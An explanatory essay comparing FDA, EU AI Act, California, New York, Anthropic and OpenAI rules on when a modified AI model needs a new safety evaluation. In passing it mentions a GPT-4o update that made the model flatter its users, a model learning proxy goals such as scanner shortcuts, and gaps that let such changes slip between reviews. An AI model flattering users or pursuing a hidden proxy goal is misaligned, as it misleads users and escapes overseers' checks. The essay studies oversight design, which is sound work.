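In the United States, the maker of a medical device cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. This is slow for software that improves through retraining. With a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future changes in the original application, and the FDA authorises them along with the device. The maker can then make those changes without a new application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

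*FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, by Vecchione, lists the three parts of a plan: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. Suppose a program marks possible tumours on chest scans. In the first part, the maker might describe retraining it on images from a new scanner. The second part would specify the data, the retraining procedure and a pass mark, such as finding 92% of tumours with no more false alarms than before. In the third, the maker would weigh the benefits against the risks, including worse performance on images from the old scanner.

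If the retrained program misses the pass mark, the maker cannot release it under the plan. A change that the plan does not describe is subject to the normal rules. The plan must also keep the device within its intended use, so it could not allow a program that marks possible tumours to start recommending chemotherapy. The original device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker cannot sell an inadequate product on the promise of improving it later.

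The quantity measured here is performance on tests chosen in advance. For a tumour detector, this is close to the objective, since people want it to mark what an expert would mark. The protection still depends on the test data because the plan, like an uncertainty set in robust planning, covers only what somebody thought to list. For example, a program that had learned to recognise the scanner used for the sickest patients could pass if the test images came from the same hospitals.

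### Intended purpose and compliance in the EU

The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, such as programs that screen job applicants. The provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, and repeat it after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

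For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's plans, but for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The European Union amended the Act in 2026, partly to limit the term "safety component" to systems that could harm health or safety. This affects which systems count as high-risk, and therefore how many providers must consider the rule.

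Tracking intended purpose is reasonable because a new purpose often brings situations that the original evidence did not cover. But the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Offering a product to teenagers probably changes its purpose if the provider described it as being for office workers, but doesn't if the provider described it as being for the general public, even though the model gets the same new users in both cases.

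A changed objective would often affect compliance, the other half of the definition, because the Act requires accuracy, robustness and human oversight. However, a provider may have to test the modified system to find out whether it still complies, and that testing is already part of the evaluation that the rule was supposed to trigger.

### A third of the original compute

Most chat assistants are not high-risk systems, but the models behind them come under separate rules for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider with legal obligations of its own. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission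 assumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the company cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

For a model of fixed size, training compute is roughly proportional to the amount of text. If the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 5 trillion. If each of the 6,000 fine-tuning examples has 500 tokens, the company trains on 3 million tokens, which is less than a millionth of the threshold.

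Compute is a poor guide to whether the objective has changed, since fine-tuning GPT-4o on secure code took about as much compute as fine-tuning it on insecure code. It may be a better guide to capability, which is closer to the Commission's concern, because adding a lot of new ability usually takes a lot of training.

The threshold only determines who counts as a provider, and a company that crosses it has obligations only for its own modification. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, notes that the threshold never applies to the original developer, whose later changes all belong to the same model's life cycle. It would therefore not have applied to the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, however large that update was.

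### "Substantially modified" models in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including operations from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a company that only uses, hosts or builds on other developers' models is not covered.

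Both laws require developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the release date, supported languages and types of output among the report's contents. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. This duty to disclose leads to a new evaluation only if the developer needs one to write the report. Deployment means making the model available to third parties, so a version that stays inside the company needs no report.

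Neither law sets a number for "substantially". Instead, large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide that a model has been modified enough to require disclosure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reports that a new state office can make rules to implement the law, so New York may become more specific.

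For now, which changes need a new evaluation depends on the developer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, does not contain the phrase "substantially modified". It does list reasons to update a model's report under the EU rules, including further training that materially changes capabilities, uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and serious incidents. OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risks have changed, but it does not promise to.

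Including integrations is useful because it covers cases where an unchanged model gets a new tool. But the framework concerns severe harm, such as an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so an update that made a model flatter its users could leave all of the framework's risk estimates unchanged.

### From a compute multiple to a judgement

Developers' own safety policies mostly rely on capability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Evaluating a model against such thresholds takes weeks, so developers need a quicker test to decide when to do it.

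Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used two such rules. Under one of them, Anthropic carried out a comprehensive assessment if a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last model assessed this way. Effective compute expresses an improvement in performance on relevant tasks as the increase in training compute that would have produced it. If a developer doubles the actual compute and also finds a training method worth another doubling, the gain is fourfold.

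This rule had a sound baseline because Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed. Five successive gains of 35% compound to about 4.5 times the baseline, so the fifth would trigger an assessment.

The other trigger was six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements, such as better prompts or software that helps the model act as an agent. Anthropic measured these in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. The interval was originally three months. Anthropic lengthened it after finishing one round of evaluations three days late, arguing that more time would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the change, objected to the promise to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due and preferred a firm commitment to assess models at least every six months.

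Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, has no compute multiple. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Between reports, it publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research.

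The new wording allows for risks that a compute multiple would miss, but outsiders can't check it as easily. Two engineers with the same data should roughly agree on whether a gain was fourfold, but they could disagree about "significantly". Anthropic had written in February 2026 that ruling out one of its capability thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

A fixed schedule may be the most useful part of the policy for detecting changes in the objective, although elapsed time is not itself evidence of a change. Each Risk Report includes alignment evaluations as well as capability tests, so it could reveal a lasting change in behaviour that nobody suspected. But with a report every six months, a change at a random moment would occur three months before the next report on average. The sycophantic GPT-4o was in use for less than a week, so it could easily have been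 released and withdrawn between two reports.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is more explicit about changes to deployment. It applies to updates that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. Its examples include adding "significant new features", letting customers fine-tune a model, and releasing its weights, if these changes mean the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. Incremental updates count only if they increase capability by an unexpectedly large amount. A fine-tuned version of a model below the "High" threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly.

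These conditions could detect a changed objective in one situation. OpenAI lists several claims that a company might use to argue that a capable model is safe, including that the model consistently applies human values in unfamiliar settings. If the evidence for that claim came from chat, giving the model tools would be a good reason to reopen the argument. OpenAI may since have changed these rules. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework after a model came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks.

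### Three changes under seven rules

The table shows whether each change would call for a new evaluation or report. The entries for the FDA's rules and the EU's high-risk rule apply only to products those rules cover.

| Rule | 6,000-example fine-tune | New tool, same model | New group of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | No, if planned and it passes the tests | No, if planned and it passes the tests | Yes, if the intended use changes in a major way |
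| EU substantial modification | If unplanned and it affects compliance | If unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | If unplanned and it changes the purpose or affects compliance |
| EU compute threshold | No | No | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Depends on the developer's criteria | Probably not | No |
| Anthropic's policy before 2026 | At the six-month mark | At the six-month mark | No |
| Anthropic's policy now | In the next Risk Report | In the next Risk Report | In the next Risk Report, if relevant to the risks |
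| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Only if capability rises unexpectedly | If the feature makes existing reports inapplicable | Not among the examples |

New users receive the least attention in the rules for general-purpose models, because those rules apply to the model, which stays the same when its users change. The FDA's rules and the EU's high-risk rule apply to a product with a stated use. Rules about the product are better suited to checking the learned objective, because new users can expose a proxy goal in an unchanged model.

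Brief fine-tuning is the hardest case. It uses almost no compute, doesn't change the model's purpose and usually adds little capability, so most of the rules don't require a new evaluation. That is usually the right result, since most fine-tuning does no broad harm, but the rules don't distinguish the exceptions.

### The case for simple triggers

Regulators know that compute is a crude measure, but a company can calculate it before training anything, from records that an inspector can check. A European Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, called the compute test for general-purpose models fairly straightforward and said that businesses making only small modifications "should not be unduly burdened". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning falls below the one-third threshold. Without a threshold,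 thousands of small firms might have to document changes that pose no danger.

Vaguer standards also create work for companies, even when no action turns out to be needed. A compliance guide by Sysart advises checking every model update, prompt change and adjustment to document retrieval against the EU's definition of substantial modification. Developers make a similar case for compute thresholds, though not as a permanent solution. Anthropic (2026) expects that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that capability thresholds may make sense then.

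These are good arguments for a simple rule, but they aren't reasons to base it on compute rather than other simple facts. Whether a company has added a tool, lengthened the tasks or admitted a new group of users is just as easy to establish and nearly as hard to dispute. Each of these changes may be structural. A rule based on them would trigger some unnecessary evaluations, since many new tools are harmless, but it would direct attention to changes that the original evidence may not cover.

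A list of this kind would still let most brief fine-tunes through without a full evaluation, and a short behavioural test may be worth running on those. Suppose a company makes 200 updates a year, two of which damage the objective, and a full evaluation takes 100 hours. Evaluating every update would take 20,000 hours. A one-hour test that flags 90% of the damaging updates and 5% of the harmless ones would flag about 12 updates a year. Testing every update and fully evaluating the flagged ones would take about 1,370 hours, and the test would flag an average of 1.8 of the two damaging updates. The one-third compute threshold would trigger no evaluations and so would miss both. The 90% figure is doubtful, because a short test finds only the kinds of failure that its designers included.
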